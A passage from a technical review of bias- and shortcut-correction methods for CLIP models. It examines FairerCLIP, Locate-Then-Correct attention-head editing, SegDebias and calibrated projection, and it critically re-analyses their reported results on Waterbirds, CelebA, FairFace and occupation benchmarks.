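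However, the 86.4% comes from the best of 194 models, and identifying that model required test images with group labels. Choosing the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have given 85.8% on CelebA and 73.6% on UrbanCars, but a model only two points lower on ImageNet would have given 31.2% on UrbanCars.

Newer models can also benefit from correction. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests a background-correction method on SigLIP 2 and on a CLIP model with a more recent convolutional encoder. On Waterbirds, it reports gains for the CLIP model close to those in its main experiments. A method tested only on OpenAI's 2021 models may be fixing errors that a different encoder would have avoided, so it should also be compared with an uncorrected recent model using the same prompts.

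## FairerCLIP: hair colour, cheekbones and two kinds of correlation

Most methods for correcting CLIP treat the link between blond hair and gender in CelebA, like the link between waterbirds and water, as an accident of the data that a classifier should ignore. Dehdashtian and colleagues argue that some links are not accidents and need a different test. Their method, FairerCLIP, transforms CLIP's image and text embeddings so that they depend less on a sensitive attribute such as sex. In their experiments, it reduced one measure of sex bias in recognising high cheekbones almost to zero, and it did about as well as earlier methods on hair colour and birds. But hair colour does not clearly meet the paper's own definition of a spurious link, and in a 2026 rerun FairerCLIP barely changed CLIP's results.

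### Is hair colour independent of sex?

Dehdashtian and colleagues call a correlation between a target and a sensitive attribute spurious if the two are independent in reality and correlated only in the data. Their example is hair colour and sex. If the two are dependent in reality, they call the relationship intrinsic dependence. Their example is high cheekbones and sex, since they say men have high cheekbones more often than women.

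In CelebA's labels, however, high cheekbones are correlated with sex. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) reports that women make up 72% of the people labelled as having high cheekbones in the training set and 94% of those labelled as blond. Given the number of men and women in the set, about 56% of women and 30% of men have the cheekbones label, while 24% of women and 2% of men have the blond label. A method trained on these labels is therefore exposed to a strong correlation with sex in both cases.

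Hair colour is not clearly independent of sex outside the dataset either. According to *Genomic analysis of male puberty timing highlights shared genetic basis*, men of European ancestry have darker natural hair than women, a difference that appears in adolescence. *Effects of Aging on Hair Color, Melanosomes, and Melanin Composition* reports darker hair in Japanese men than in Japanese women up to the age of 40. In the Canadian sample of *A large Canadian cohort provides insights into the genetic architecture*, however, only black hair differed by sex, and blond hair was about equally common in men and women. Still, independence from sex is hard to defend for hair colour in photographs, which also show dyed hair. Lin, Mbarek and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability and Genome-Wide Association Studies for Hair Color*, cite a figure of over 75% for the share of American women who dye their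 hair.

Other researchers sort these attributes differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues call both blond hair and high cheekbones "gender-independent" because the annotators seemed to apply each label the same way to men and women. *CAT* (2022) also groups the two together, as unrelated to sex but biased in CelebA.

The disagreement is typical of the field. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% defined spurious correlations by cause and effect. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it would not generalise to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%) or was harmful (28%). Boddeti, who co-wrote FairerCLIP, had used a definition based on generalisation in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023), which describes spurious correlations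 as the result of a model learning unreliable features.

Hair colour and cheekbones are alike by the relevance standard, since being a woman is not part of having blond hair or high cheekbones. The practical distinction that matters for a classifier is whether the attribute is more common in one group than another among the people the classifier will be used on.

### Why unequal base rates force a choice

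Suppose 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men have high cheekbones, which is close to CelebA's proportions. The table compares five invented classifiers. "Found" means people with high cheekbones whom the classifier labels correctly, and "false alarms" means people without high cheekbones whom it labels as having them.

| Classifier | Women found (of 60) | Women, false alarms (of 40) | Men found (of 30) | Men, false alarms (of 70) | Positive answers, women and men |
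|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 60 and 30 |
| 90% right in every group | 54 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 58 and 34 |
| Equal rates, errors shared evenly | 45 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 45 and 45 |
| Equal rates, everyone found | 60 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 and 60 |
| Coin flip | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 50 and 50 |

Independence from sex is the same as demographic parity. As Hardt and colleagues pointed out, a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ, and so does the classifier here that is 90% accurate in all four groups. Any classifier that gives men and women positive answers at the same rate makes at least 30 errors among the 200 people, because it has to miss some women or wrongly label some men.

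The third classifier is 85% accurate for both women and men, but this overall accuracy doesn't show that it identifies all the men with high cheekbones and only 75% of the women with them. The fourth classifier identifies everyone with high cheekbones, so its equal opportunity difference is zero, but all its errors are on men. Only the coin flip, which is useless as a classifier, has equal rates and equal accuracy in every class.

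The general rule takes one line. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the base rates in the two groups, and suppose that the classifier has the same true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$ in both. Its rates of positive answers then differ by

$$(p_1-p_0)(t-f)$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if $t=f$, which means the answer does not depend on the true label.

Waterbirds avoids the conflict because its test set is balanced, so a classifier can ignore the background without losing accuracy. CelebA's test set keeps the unequal rates of blond hair, so the conflict applies to hair colour as much as to cheekbones.

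*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared bias-mitigation methods for ordinary image networks and found this difference. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, but this was harder on datasets of people. For wavy hair in CelebA, a method that penalises differences between the sexes raised the demographic parity score from 67.2 to 93.1, where 100 means equal rates, but accuracy fell from 86.6% to 80.3%.

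### What FairerCLIP maximises

FairerCLIP leaves CLIP frozen and learns one function for the image embeddings and another for the text embeddings. To measure how strongly a new embedding $Z$ depends on a sensitive attribute $S$, Dehdashtian and colleagues use

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z,S)=\sum_j\sum_\beta \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(Z_j,\beta(S)\bigr)^2$$

Here $Z_j$ is one entry of the embedding, and $\beta$ ranges over a set of functions that can together describe any function of $S$. Covariance with age alone could miss an entry that is high for both the young and the old, but covariance with other functions of age would detect it.

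When $S$ has only two values, such as male and female, any function of $S$ is a constant plus a multiple of $S$, so $\mathrm{Dep}$ is proportional to the squared difference between the two groups' averages. A value of zero therefore implies only that the averages are equal, although Dehdashtian and colleagues state that it implies independence. The women's scores could still be more spread out than the men's.

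The full objective is

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

where $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ are the new image and text embeddings and $Y$ is the target. The terms with $Y$ keep information about the class, and the terms with $S$ penalise information about the sensitive attribute. The last term keeps images aligned with their texts, since CLIP classifies by comparing them.

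This formula does not distinguish intrinsic from spurious dependence. It penalises any link between the embedding and $S$ in the training data, which pushes towards demographic parity rather than equal opportunity. The same group acknowledged this limit for an earlier method with the same kind of measure. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) instead measures dependence on $S$ separately within each class. A perfect classifier then receives no penalty, because everyone in a class gets the same answer.

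### Solving it in turns

The new embeddings are kernel functions, which compute each output from an image's similarity to the training images:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

Because similarity falls off nonlinearly, $f$ can separate images that no linear function of CLIP's embedding could. But $f$ is linear in the weights $\theta_i$, so the objective has an exact solution if either the images or the texts stay fixed.

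With the text side fixed, the objective is a quadratic function of the image weights $v$. A constraint $v^{\top}Cv=1$ prevents the solution from growing without limit. The best weights satisfy

$$(B_Y-\tau B_S+\tau_z B_T)\,v=\lambda\,C\,v$$

where the three $B$ matrices record the links with the class, the sensitive attribute and the texts. This is an eigenvalue problem, and the solution with the largest $\lambda$ is the best. FairerCLIP then fixes the images, solves for the texts in the same way, and repeats. Each step finds its own optimum, although that does not guarantee the best pair overall.

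Comparing every pair of training images would be slow on a dataset as large as CelebA, so Dehdashtian and colleagues approximate the kernel, using 8,000 random features for CelebA and 3,000 for Waterbirds. Training took 222 seconds on CelebA, compared with 20,602 for a contrastive adapter, and 32 seconds on Waterbirds, compared with 1,202.

### Training on CLIP's own guesses

Without class labels, FairerCLIP starts from CLIP's zero-shot predictions of both the class and the sensitive attribute. After each round, it predicts the classes again from the new embeddings and trains on the revised predictions. It never revises its predictions of the sensitive attribute, because the new embeddings contain less and less information about it.

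FairerCLIP achieves higher worst-group accuracy when it updates CLIP's original class guesses. On CelebA hair colour with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 72.8% for zero-shot CLIP, 81.1% after training on the original guesses and 86.1% with updated ones. Even this version needs some labels, since Dehdashtian and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose the penalty strengths and the number of random features. Users also have to name the sensitive attribute.

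### Birds and blond hair

The table shows worst-group accuracy. For deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits the last layer on balanced groups, each column shows the better of two versions.

| | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained with class labels* | | | | |
| DFR | 66.1% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 83.9% |
| Contrastive adapter | 82.5% | 88.4% | 85.3% | 83.9% |
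| FairerCLIP | 75.4% | 81.5% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| *No class labels* | | | | |
| Zero-shot | 39.6% | 75.9% | 45.3% | 72.8% |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0% | 82.2% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| FairerCLIP | 74.8% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 86.1% |

With class labels, FairerCLIP and the contrastive adapter perform too similarly on ViT-L/14 to tell which is better, because scores there vary by one to two points between training runs. On ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter is about seven points better on both benchmarks. Dehdashtian and colleagues blame ResNet-50's embeddings, which they found contain less information about the birds and more about the background than ViT-L/14's. But the contrastive adapter uses the same embeddings, so they must contain more usable information than FairerCLIP extracted.

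The contrastive-adapter scores are within two points of those Zhang and Ré published, including on CelebA with ResNet-50, where the rerun by You and colleagues had fallen 26 points short.

Without class labels, FairerCLIP has a clear advantage on ViT-L/14, where it beats calibrated projection by nine to ten points. The comparison favours FairerCLIP because it learns from thousands of unlabelled images of the task, while calibrated projection uses none.

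The penalty on sex accounts for only part of FairerCLIP's result on hair colour. On ViT-L/14, an ordinary linear probe scored 30.4%, FairerCLIP with class labels and no penalty scored 72.2%, and adding the penalty raised its score to 86.7%. Much of the first gain may come from balancing the numbers of blond and non-blond people before training.

Tan and colleagues found no such benefit when they ran FairerCLIP themselves. On Waterbirds, CLIP's accuracy went from 78.1% to 77.8%, and its accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds went from 74.5% to 73.5%. For wavy hair in CelebA, both accuracy and the gap between the sexes changed by less than half a point. Their "worst" score separates the images only by background, so it could miss a gain for waterbirds on land. But their equalised odds score, which compares the backgrounds within each kind of bird, also fell slightly.

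This is the only independent test here, because later comparisons such as *SegDebias* repeat FairerCLIP's published scores. The failure suggests that the gains are not easy to reproduce, but it does not refute the original results, since a different CLIP model or different settings could explain it.

### Do earlier methods fail on cheekbones?

The cheekbones test measures average accuracy and the equal opportunity difference (EOD) between men and women. EOD is calculated only on people with high cheekbones. All methods except zero-shot CLIP used class labels in training.

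| | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, EOD | ViT-L/14, accuracy | ViT-L/14, EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50.5% | 5.8 | 48.8% | 2.8 |
| Linear probe | 84.8% | 19.0 | 84.8% | 14.0 |
| Ordinary adapter | 85.3% | 11.0 | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| DFR, upsampled | 83.6% | 4.1 | 84.1% | 6.6 |
| Contrastive adapter | 84.2% | 1.0 | 83.6% | 6.3 |
| FairerCLIP | 83.4% | 0.02 | 83.8% | 0.005 |

Dehdashtian and colleagues did not include calibrated projection. They conclude that earlier methods reduce spurious correlations but are less effective against intrinsic dependence.

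The table hardly supports this claim for ResNet-50. DFR removed more than three quarters of the linear probe's difference, and the contrastive adapter removed nearly all of it. If the test set has the same base rates as the training set, it contains about 2,300 men and 6,900 women with high cheekbones. The standard error of the difference is then about one point, so the contrastive adapter's remaining difference of 1.0 could be due to chance. The ViT-L/14 results support the claim better, since earlier methods left a difference of more than six points and FairerCLIP left almost none.

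Tuning also partly explains the near-zero values. With no penalty, a classifier will probably find a larger share of the women with high cheekbones than of the men, since high cheekbones are more common among women in the training data. A very strong penalty pushes it towards equal rates of positive answers, which can reverse the difference, as in the third row of the table of invented classifiers. The difference passes through zero somewhere between these extremes, and labelled validation images can be used to choose a penalty near that point. A difference of 0.005 points is smaller than the effect of a single photograph of a man with high cheekbones, about 0.04 points.

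FairerCLIP's penalty still reduced the difference on ViT-L/14. Without it, the difference was 6.4 points, about the same as the contrastive adapter's. Average accuracy was 83.8% with or without the penalty.

Even on ViT-L/14, the experiment does not show that intrinsic dependence caused the earlier methods to do worse, because hair colour and cheekbones differ in several other ways. Blond hair is much rarer than high cheekbones, and zero-shot CLIP can recognise it, while its accuracy on cheekbones is close to chance. A method that infers groups from CLIP's mistakes would therefore learn little on the cheekbone task, whereas FairerCLIP receives CLIP's prediction of each person's sex. The experiment also measures worst-group accuracy for hair but EOD for cheekbones. A better test would keep one attribute and one measure, and vary only how strongly the attribute depends on sex in the training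 and test images.

The Chicago Face Database is a harder test, with only 597 photographs, half of them for training. The task is to predict whether people rated a face as more attractive than average, with sex as the sensitive attribute. FairerCLIP's gap between average and worst-group accuracy was 21.8 points, compared with 53.7 for the contrastive adapter. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that the earlier methods failed almost completely on the worst group. With about 240 test images divided among four groups, the exact figures are uncertain, but the two methods differ by a large margin. Because the training set is so small, this result is better evidence about learning from few images than about intrinsic dependence.

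### Searching FairFace

Dehdashtian and colleagues also ranked FairFace photographs by similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a criminal person" and calculated MaxSkew, where lower is better, for the top 1,000.

| | ViT-B/32, sex | ViT-B/32, race | ViT-L/14, sex | ViT-L/14, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.206 | 0.768 |
| Projection only | 0.146 | 0.755 | 0.349 | 0.605 |
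| Calibrated projection | 0.102 | 0.638 | 0.200 | 0.461 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.097 | 0.408 | 0.099 | 0.428 |

For a single query on ViT-L/14, the drop from 0.206 to 0.099 would mean that the more common sex fills about 55% of the top places instead of 61%. FairerCLIP's clearest lead over calibrated projection is for race on ViT-B/32. For sex on that model, the two methods score almost the same.

With equal desired shares, a random ranking would have even lower skew, about 0.06 for sex and 0.29 for race, because FairFace is 53% male and its largest racial group makes up 19% of the photographs. FairerCLIP could therefore have lowered the skew partly by making the ranking less informative.

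Its settings make this plausible. Dehdashtian and colleagues list an output of one number per image for FairFace. The cosine similarity of two single numbers can only be 1 or −1, so it cannot rank thousands of photographs. They must have ranked the images by some other score or broken many ties, and arbitrary tie-breaking would itself make the results more balanced.

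## Correcting attention heads for background bias and gender bias

FairerCLIP, RoboShot and calibrated projection all edit finished embeddings. A vision transformer sums the outputs of several hundred components to form its image embedding, so another option is to find the few that carry a shortcut and change only those. Yeo and colleagues' Locate-Then-Correct (LTC) does this. With ViT-L/14, LTC raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.5% to 74.6%, but it lowered gender skew in searches of FairFace only from 0.301 to 0.262.

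### An embedding as a sum of heads

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus one extra vector that becomes the image embedding. In every layer, several attention heads gather information from the patches, and a small feed-forward network then processes the result. Each layer adds its output to the running total instead of replacing it. The embedding of image $x$ is therefore

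$$f(x)=r(x)+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}(x)+\sum_{l}m_l(x)$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m_l$ that of the feed-forward network, and $r$ the starting vector. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in all.

The difference between two class scores splits up in the same way. Suppose that, for a waterbird on land, one head favours "landbird" by 0.04, another favours "waterbird" by 0.02, and everything else favours "waterbird" by 0.01. The total favours "landbird" by 0.01, so CLIP misclassifies the image. Mean-ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many images. If the first head's average favours neither class, ablating that head makes "waterbird" win by 0.03.

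*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) found that few components have much direct effect. Mean-ablating every feed-forward network in ViT-L/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%, and most of the attention layers' direct effect came from the last four.

To find out what the heads in those four layers do, they wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with about 3,500 image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT, and finds the one along which a head's output varies most from image to image. It subtracts that description's direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, then repeats. One head's top descriptions were "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Urban subway station", so it seems to respond to places. Others seem to specialise in colours, shapes or counting,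 though many have no clear role.

Gandelsman and colleagues read these lists, picked out the heads that seemed to encode location, and mean-ablated them. The table shows accuracy on Waterbirds for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |

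Both mismatched groups improved and both matched groups stayed about the same, as expected if the classifier relied less on the background. A general shift towards one class would have helped one kind of bird and hurt the other. The effect was smaller on other models, with worst-group accuracy rising from 45.6% to 57.5% for ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% for ViT-H/14. As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads five times and kept the best result. On ViT-L/14, the best result was 57.7%, ten points above the starting score, so some of the gain may not depend on choosing location heads.

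### Finding heads from mistakes

LTC replaces the manual reading with a comparison between right and wrong answers:

1. Take labelled images whose class and spurious attribute do not match, such as waterbirds on land, and separate those that CLIP gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. For each image, find the head that contributes most to the chosen class over the alternative.
3. Calculate how often each head comes first among the wrong answers and among the right ones.
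4. Treat heads that come first clearly more often in wrong answers as spurious, and those that do so in right answers as class heads.
5. Mean-ablate the spurious heads.
6. Apply RoboShot's boosting step to the class heads alone, using visual differences between the classes named by GPT-4o.

(The paper's notation switches between the predicted class and the true class in step 2, but the procedure makes sense only with the predicted one.)

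On ViT-L/14, LTC changes only three heads for Waterbirds, one spurious and two that encode class information. It applies the same changes to every test image, so users need no labels at test time.

Locating the heads requires labels for the class and the spurious attribute. Yeo and colleagues say they take these labels from the validation set, but the sizes they list, 4,795 images with 240 mismatched, are those of the Waterbirds training set. A second version, LTC-Ŝ, replaces the attribute labels with CLIP's zero-shot predictions, but it still needs class labels, and someone has to name the attribute.

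### Results on birds

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets. None of these methods trains any weights. The TextSpan row shows Yeo and colleagues' own attempt to remove location heads.

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7% (72.1%) | 44.5% (72.3%) | 50.3% (69.5%) |
| TextSpan | 62.3% (76.7%) | 61.8% (78.5%) | 58.7% (71.5%) |
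| Calibrated projection | 68.1% (73.3%) | 73.3% (78.6%) | 18.1% (41.9%) |
| RoboShot | 57.5% (63.0%) | 70.5% (79.0%) | 60.7% (71.6%) |
| LTC-Ŝ, predicted backgrounds | 61.8% (72.0%) | 75.5% (84.0%) | 73.7% (77.4%) |
| LTC, true backgrounds | 73.3% (74.6%) | 74.6% (84.1%) | 71.3% (74.9%) |

With true labels, LTC leads the best alternative by 5.2, 1.3 and 10.6 points. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gain of over 50% claimed in the abstract of both the original paper and the 2026 conference version, *Locate then Correct*. On ViT-L/14, LTC's clearer advantage over calibrated projection is in average accuracy, which is 5.5 points higher.

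Predicted backgrounds work as well as true ones on the two larger models but are 11.5 points worse on ViT-B/16. That model is sensitive to which images the search uses. When Yeo and colleagues ran the search on all the images instead of only the mismatched ones, LTC boosted the wrong heads in ViT-B/16 and worst-group accuracy fell to 15%. In ViT-L/14, LTC found the same heads with both sets of images.

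LTC can also be added to a trained classifier. Combined with a version of Just Train Twice, it reached 89.6% on ViT-L/14, compared with 81.6% for that classifier alone and 83.7% for a contrastive adapter.

The gains almost disappear on CounterAnimal's real photographs. Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they found on Waterbirds, and accuracy on the hard set rose by 0.4 points for ViT-B/16, 0.2 for ViT-L/14 and 1.1 for ViT-H/14. TextSpan, RoboShot and calibrated projection all lowered accuracy on that set. A head that links water with waterbirds may have little to do with why CLIP misclassifies a polar bear on grass. Much of the CounterAnimal gap also has causes other than the background.

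### Results on occupations and faces

For gender, Yeo and colleagues used GenderBias-VL, a set of generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. For each picture, CLIP must choose between the person's occupation and one stereotypically associated with the other gender. They located heads using 25 occupations and tested on the other 152, measuring the absolute difference in accuracy between men and women. They then reused the spurious heads on FairFace, without further tuning, for searches such as "a photo of an evil person".

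The first three columns show the average gender difference, in points, for the ten occupations where each unmodified model was most biased. The last three show MaxSkew for the top 1,000 FairFace results. Lower values are better throughout.

| | Occupations, B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | FairFace, B/16 | L/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 | 0.313 | 0.301 | 0.133 |
| TextSpan | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.139 |
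| Calibrated projection | 36.2 | 29.7 | 32.5 | 0.238 | 0.214 | 0.178 |
| RoboShot | 65.2 | 52.6 | 65.1 | | | |
| LTC | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 | 0.168 | 0.262 | 0.120 |

LTC has the smallest difference on the ten worst occupations for every model. Over all 152 occupations, it roughly matches calibrated projection, at 9.4 to 10.1 points compared with 9.2 to 10.2. CLIP predicts gender correctly in 99% of these pictures, so LTC-Ŝ gives the same results as LTC. RoboShot barely helps, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to safeguards that stop the language model from naming gender as a likely bias.

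In searches of GenderBias-VL itself, LTC lowered MaxSkew for the top ten results from 0.27–0.30 to 0.21–0.23 over all occupations. Ten random draws from a large, balanced collection would score about 0.21 on average, so this test leaves almost no room for further improvement.

On FairFace, LTC and TextSpan have the same scores to three decimal places on two models, probably because they removed the same heads. For a single query on ViT-L/14, LTC's improvement would mean that the more common gender fills about 65% of the top places instead of 68%. Calibrated projection does better there, at about 62%.

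These searches have no correct class for a word like "evil", so Yeo and colleagues could only use LTC to remove heads, not to boost them. Boosting is the more powerful of the two steps. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, boosting alone raised worst-group accuracy by 28.4 points, while removal alone raised it by 7.3.

### Separating the target with a segmentation model

*SegDebias* edits the image instead of the attention heads. For each test image, a detector and a segmentation model outline the target, such as the bird. The method then alters the background, meaning everything outside the outline, until it is almost equally similar to every class prompt. It then puts the target back and classifies the whole image. Users must specify which region defines the class, but they don't have to name the shortcut.

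With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, *SegDebias* reports 71.6% worst-group accuracy and 88.2% average accuracy, up from 45.3% and 84.4% for zero-shot classification. The zero-shot figures match Chuang and colleagues' to the decimal and may have been copied from them. Worst-group accuracy improves less on smaller models. With ViT-B/16 it rises from 25.8% to 36.4%, but average accuracy falls by five points. With ViT-B/32 it rises from 41.5% to 50.2%, but average accuracy falls by eight points.

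Balancing the background works better than deleting it. ViT-L/14 scored only 56.5% when everything except the bird was masked. An empty background may favour one class, and the "waterbird" and "landbird" prompts may fail even without a background. Balancing isn't guaranteed to make the background neutral either, because the image encoder processes bird and background together once the bird is back in the image.

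Segmentation suits Waterbirds because the bird and the spurious background occupy different pixels. Hair colour in CelebA is a similar case because the hair is the target and the face is treated as part of the rest of the image. *SegDebias* can therefore neutralise the face, and it reports that worst-group accuracy rises from 72.8% to 81.6% while average accuracy falls from 87.6% to 85.1%. But the length and style of the hair remain visible and can still reveal gender.

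A related method helps much more with background bias than with gender bias. *Think Twice* (Lu, Pan and Wang, 2025) uses CLIP's own patch embeddings to find the target and then classifies that region alone. According to its supplement, worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/32 rose from 43.7% to 61.8% on Waterbirds but only from 78.9% to 81.1% on CelebA hair colour. This removed about a third of the worst-group errors on Waterbirds and a tenth on CelebA.

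Segmentation cannot help when the target is the face, as it is for high cheekbones, because the same pixels show both the cheekbones and the person's sex, so masking them removes both. It also cannot help with "a photo of a smart person", because no region of the image defines that class.

Masking the face in images of occupations while keeping the clothes and tools would still leave cues to gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict gender in four photo datasets balanced between men and women. The classifiers were right 58% to 66% of the time with the person blacked out, and 71% to 81% of the time when given only a list of detected objects.

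### Does finding the head explain the error?

If removing a head and changing nothing else reduces errors, the head's output contributed to them. A rise in accuracy from a new prompt or a retrained layer can't show this. But the reduction doesn't establish that the head caused the errors by encoding the background or the person's gender. To establish that, the effect should be specific to the chosen heads and should appear in the groups where relying on that information causes errors.

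Yeo and colleagues applied both of LTC's changes to randomly chosen heads as a check. The Waterbirds columns show worst-group accuracy (higher is better), and the occupation columns show the gender difference for the ten worst occupations (lower is better).

| | Waterbirds, B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | Occupations, B/16 | L/14 | H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
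| Spurious heads removed | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Class heads boosted | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

On Waterbirds, changing random heads does serious damage, so the choice of heads matters. On occupations, changing random heads reduces the gender difference more than removing the supposed gender heads does. This is partly because the test uses the ten occupations where the unmodified model did worst, so almost any disturbance is likely to bring them closer to the average. Over all 152 occupations, changing random heads reduced the difference for ViT-B/16 but slightly increased it for ViT-L/14. The large drop on the ten worst occupations is therefore weak evidence that LTC found the cause of the gender difference.

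Even on Waterbirds, most of the gain for ViT-L/14 comes from boosting, which could correct errors regardless of their cause. The head that LTC removes from this model also has surprising TextSpan descriptions, including "An image with dogs" and "Majestic soaring birds". Yeo and colleagues argue that the spurious heads encode the association between background and bird, not the background itself. When they used CLIP to classify the background instead, removing the spurious heads did much less harm than removing a different set of heads. A more direct test would be to paste the same bird onto water and land backgrounds and measure how much each head's contribution changes.

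The best evidence for gender comes from a separate study, *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna et al., 2026), which used 25,416 real photographs of people in 42 occupations to look for heads in ViT-L/14 whose outputs resemble descriptions of gender. One of the four heads it selected, head 4 in layer 23, is also the top gender head that LTC found from errors on generated pictures. Two different searches on different images are unlikely to find the same one of 384 heads by chance.

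Removing that head raised accuracy on female doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%, mostly because CLIP called fewer of them nurses. Accuracy on male doctors rose by only 1.1 points. Removing all four heads lowered Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly predicted occupation depends on gender, from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381. Yasser and colleagues chose their selection thresholds using the same measure and the same photographs, which favours their heads over the random ones. But the reduction is roughly nine times the standard deviation of the random results, so the way they chose the thresholds probably explains little of it.

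They describe the removal as a diagnosis rather than a remedy. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the information that led CLIP to label female doctors as nurses had also helped it recognise real nurses. The same search failed for age. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and removing the three heads selected for age did not change its accuracy on older guards. Age may be spread across many heads, or the text descriptions may not identify the right ones.

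## Retrieval-fairness tests for robustness methods, and worst-group tests for social-bias methods

A model can score well on worst-group accuracy and poorly on MaxSkew, or the reverse. Calibrated projection raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but in FairFace tests by four research groups it reliably reduced gender skew only on the smaller encoders. Worst-group tests of social-bias methods are scarcer. The closest is a 2026 comparison on CelebA hair colour, which reports gaps between groups but not worst-group accuracy.

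### Equal accuracy with a one-sided search

This invented example has 4,000 photographs, 1,000 each of blond women, blond men, non-blond women and non-blond men. Each photograph's margin is its similarity to the blond prompt minus its similarity to the non-blond prompt. The classifier labels a photograph "blond" if its margin is above zero. For simplicity, a search for blond hair ranks the photographs by the same margin.

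Suppose the margins of the blond women are spread evenly from −0.010 to 0.090, and those of the blond men from −0.008 to 0.072. In both groups, 90% are above zero. Suppose the classifier also correctly classifies 90% of the non-blond women and 90% of the non-blond men, and that the non-blond people it misclassifies all have margins below 0.02. Worst-group accuracy is then 90% and the gap is zero.

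But 180 of the women have margins above 0.072, higher than any man's, so the top 100 results are all women. MaxSkew@100 is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible value for two genders. The top 1,000 results contain 544 women and 456 men, and MaxSkew drops to only 0.085 at that cut-off.

A random ranking of the same photographs would have a MaxSkew of about 0.08 for the top 100 and 0.02 for the top 1,000. A classifier that guessed at random would have a worst-group accuracy of about 50%. The accurate classifier therefore does far worse on MaxSkew@100 than random guessing, which gets a nearly perfect score.

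Equal desired shares make sense in this example because it has as many blond men as blond women. The real CelebA test set has 180 blond men and 2,480 blond women, so a search that returned only blond people, in random order, would score about 0.62 even though every result was correct.

### Calibrated projection on FairFace

Chuang and colleagues searched the FairFace validation photographs with ten queries such as "a photo of a smart person" and averaged MaxSkew@1000 over the queries. They corrected each query with a projection for the attribute being measured. In the comparison with FairerCLIP, gender skew halved on ViT-B/32 but barely changed on ViT-L/14.

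MaxSkew for race on ViT-L/14 fell much more, from 0.768 to 0.461. For a single query, that drop would reduce the most common of the seven racial groups from 31% of the top places to 23%. The results for age are hard to interpret because unmodified CLIP already returned a more even mix of ages than a random ranking would. MaxSkew for age fell from 0.797 to 0.641 on ViT-B/32 and from 0.703 to 0.662 on ViT-L/14, but a random ranking would score about 1.0, because roughly 30% of the faces belong to people in their twenties and an equal share for each of the nine age bands would be 11%.

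The original paper reports both FairFace and worst-group results only for ViT-L/14. Removing backgrounds from this encoder's prompts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 23.5 points. Removing gender gained 3.3 points on CelebA hair colour and almost nothing on FairFace. Both gender results were therefore small, and neither could have been predicted from the large gain on Waterbirds.

Three other groups, including Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, have measured gender skew on FairFace with some version of this method. The table shows MaxSkew@1000 before and after correction. The queries differ between studies, so only the change within each cell is informative.

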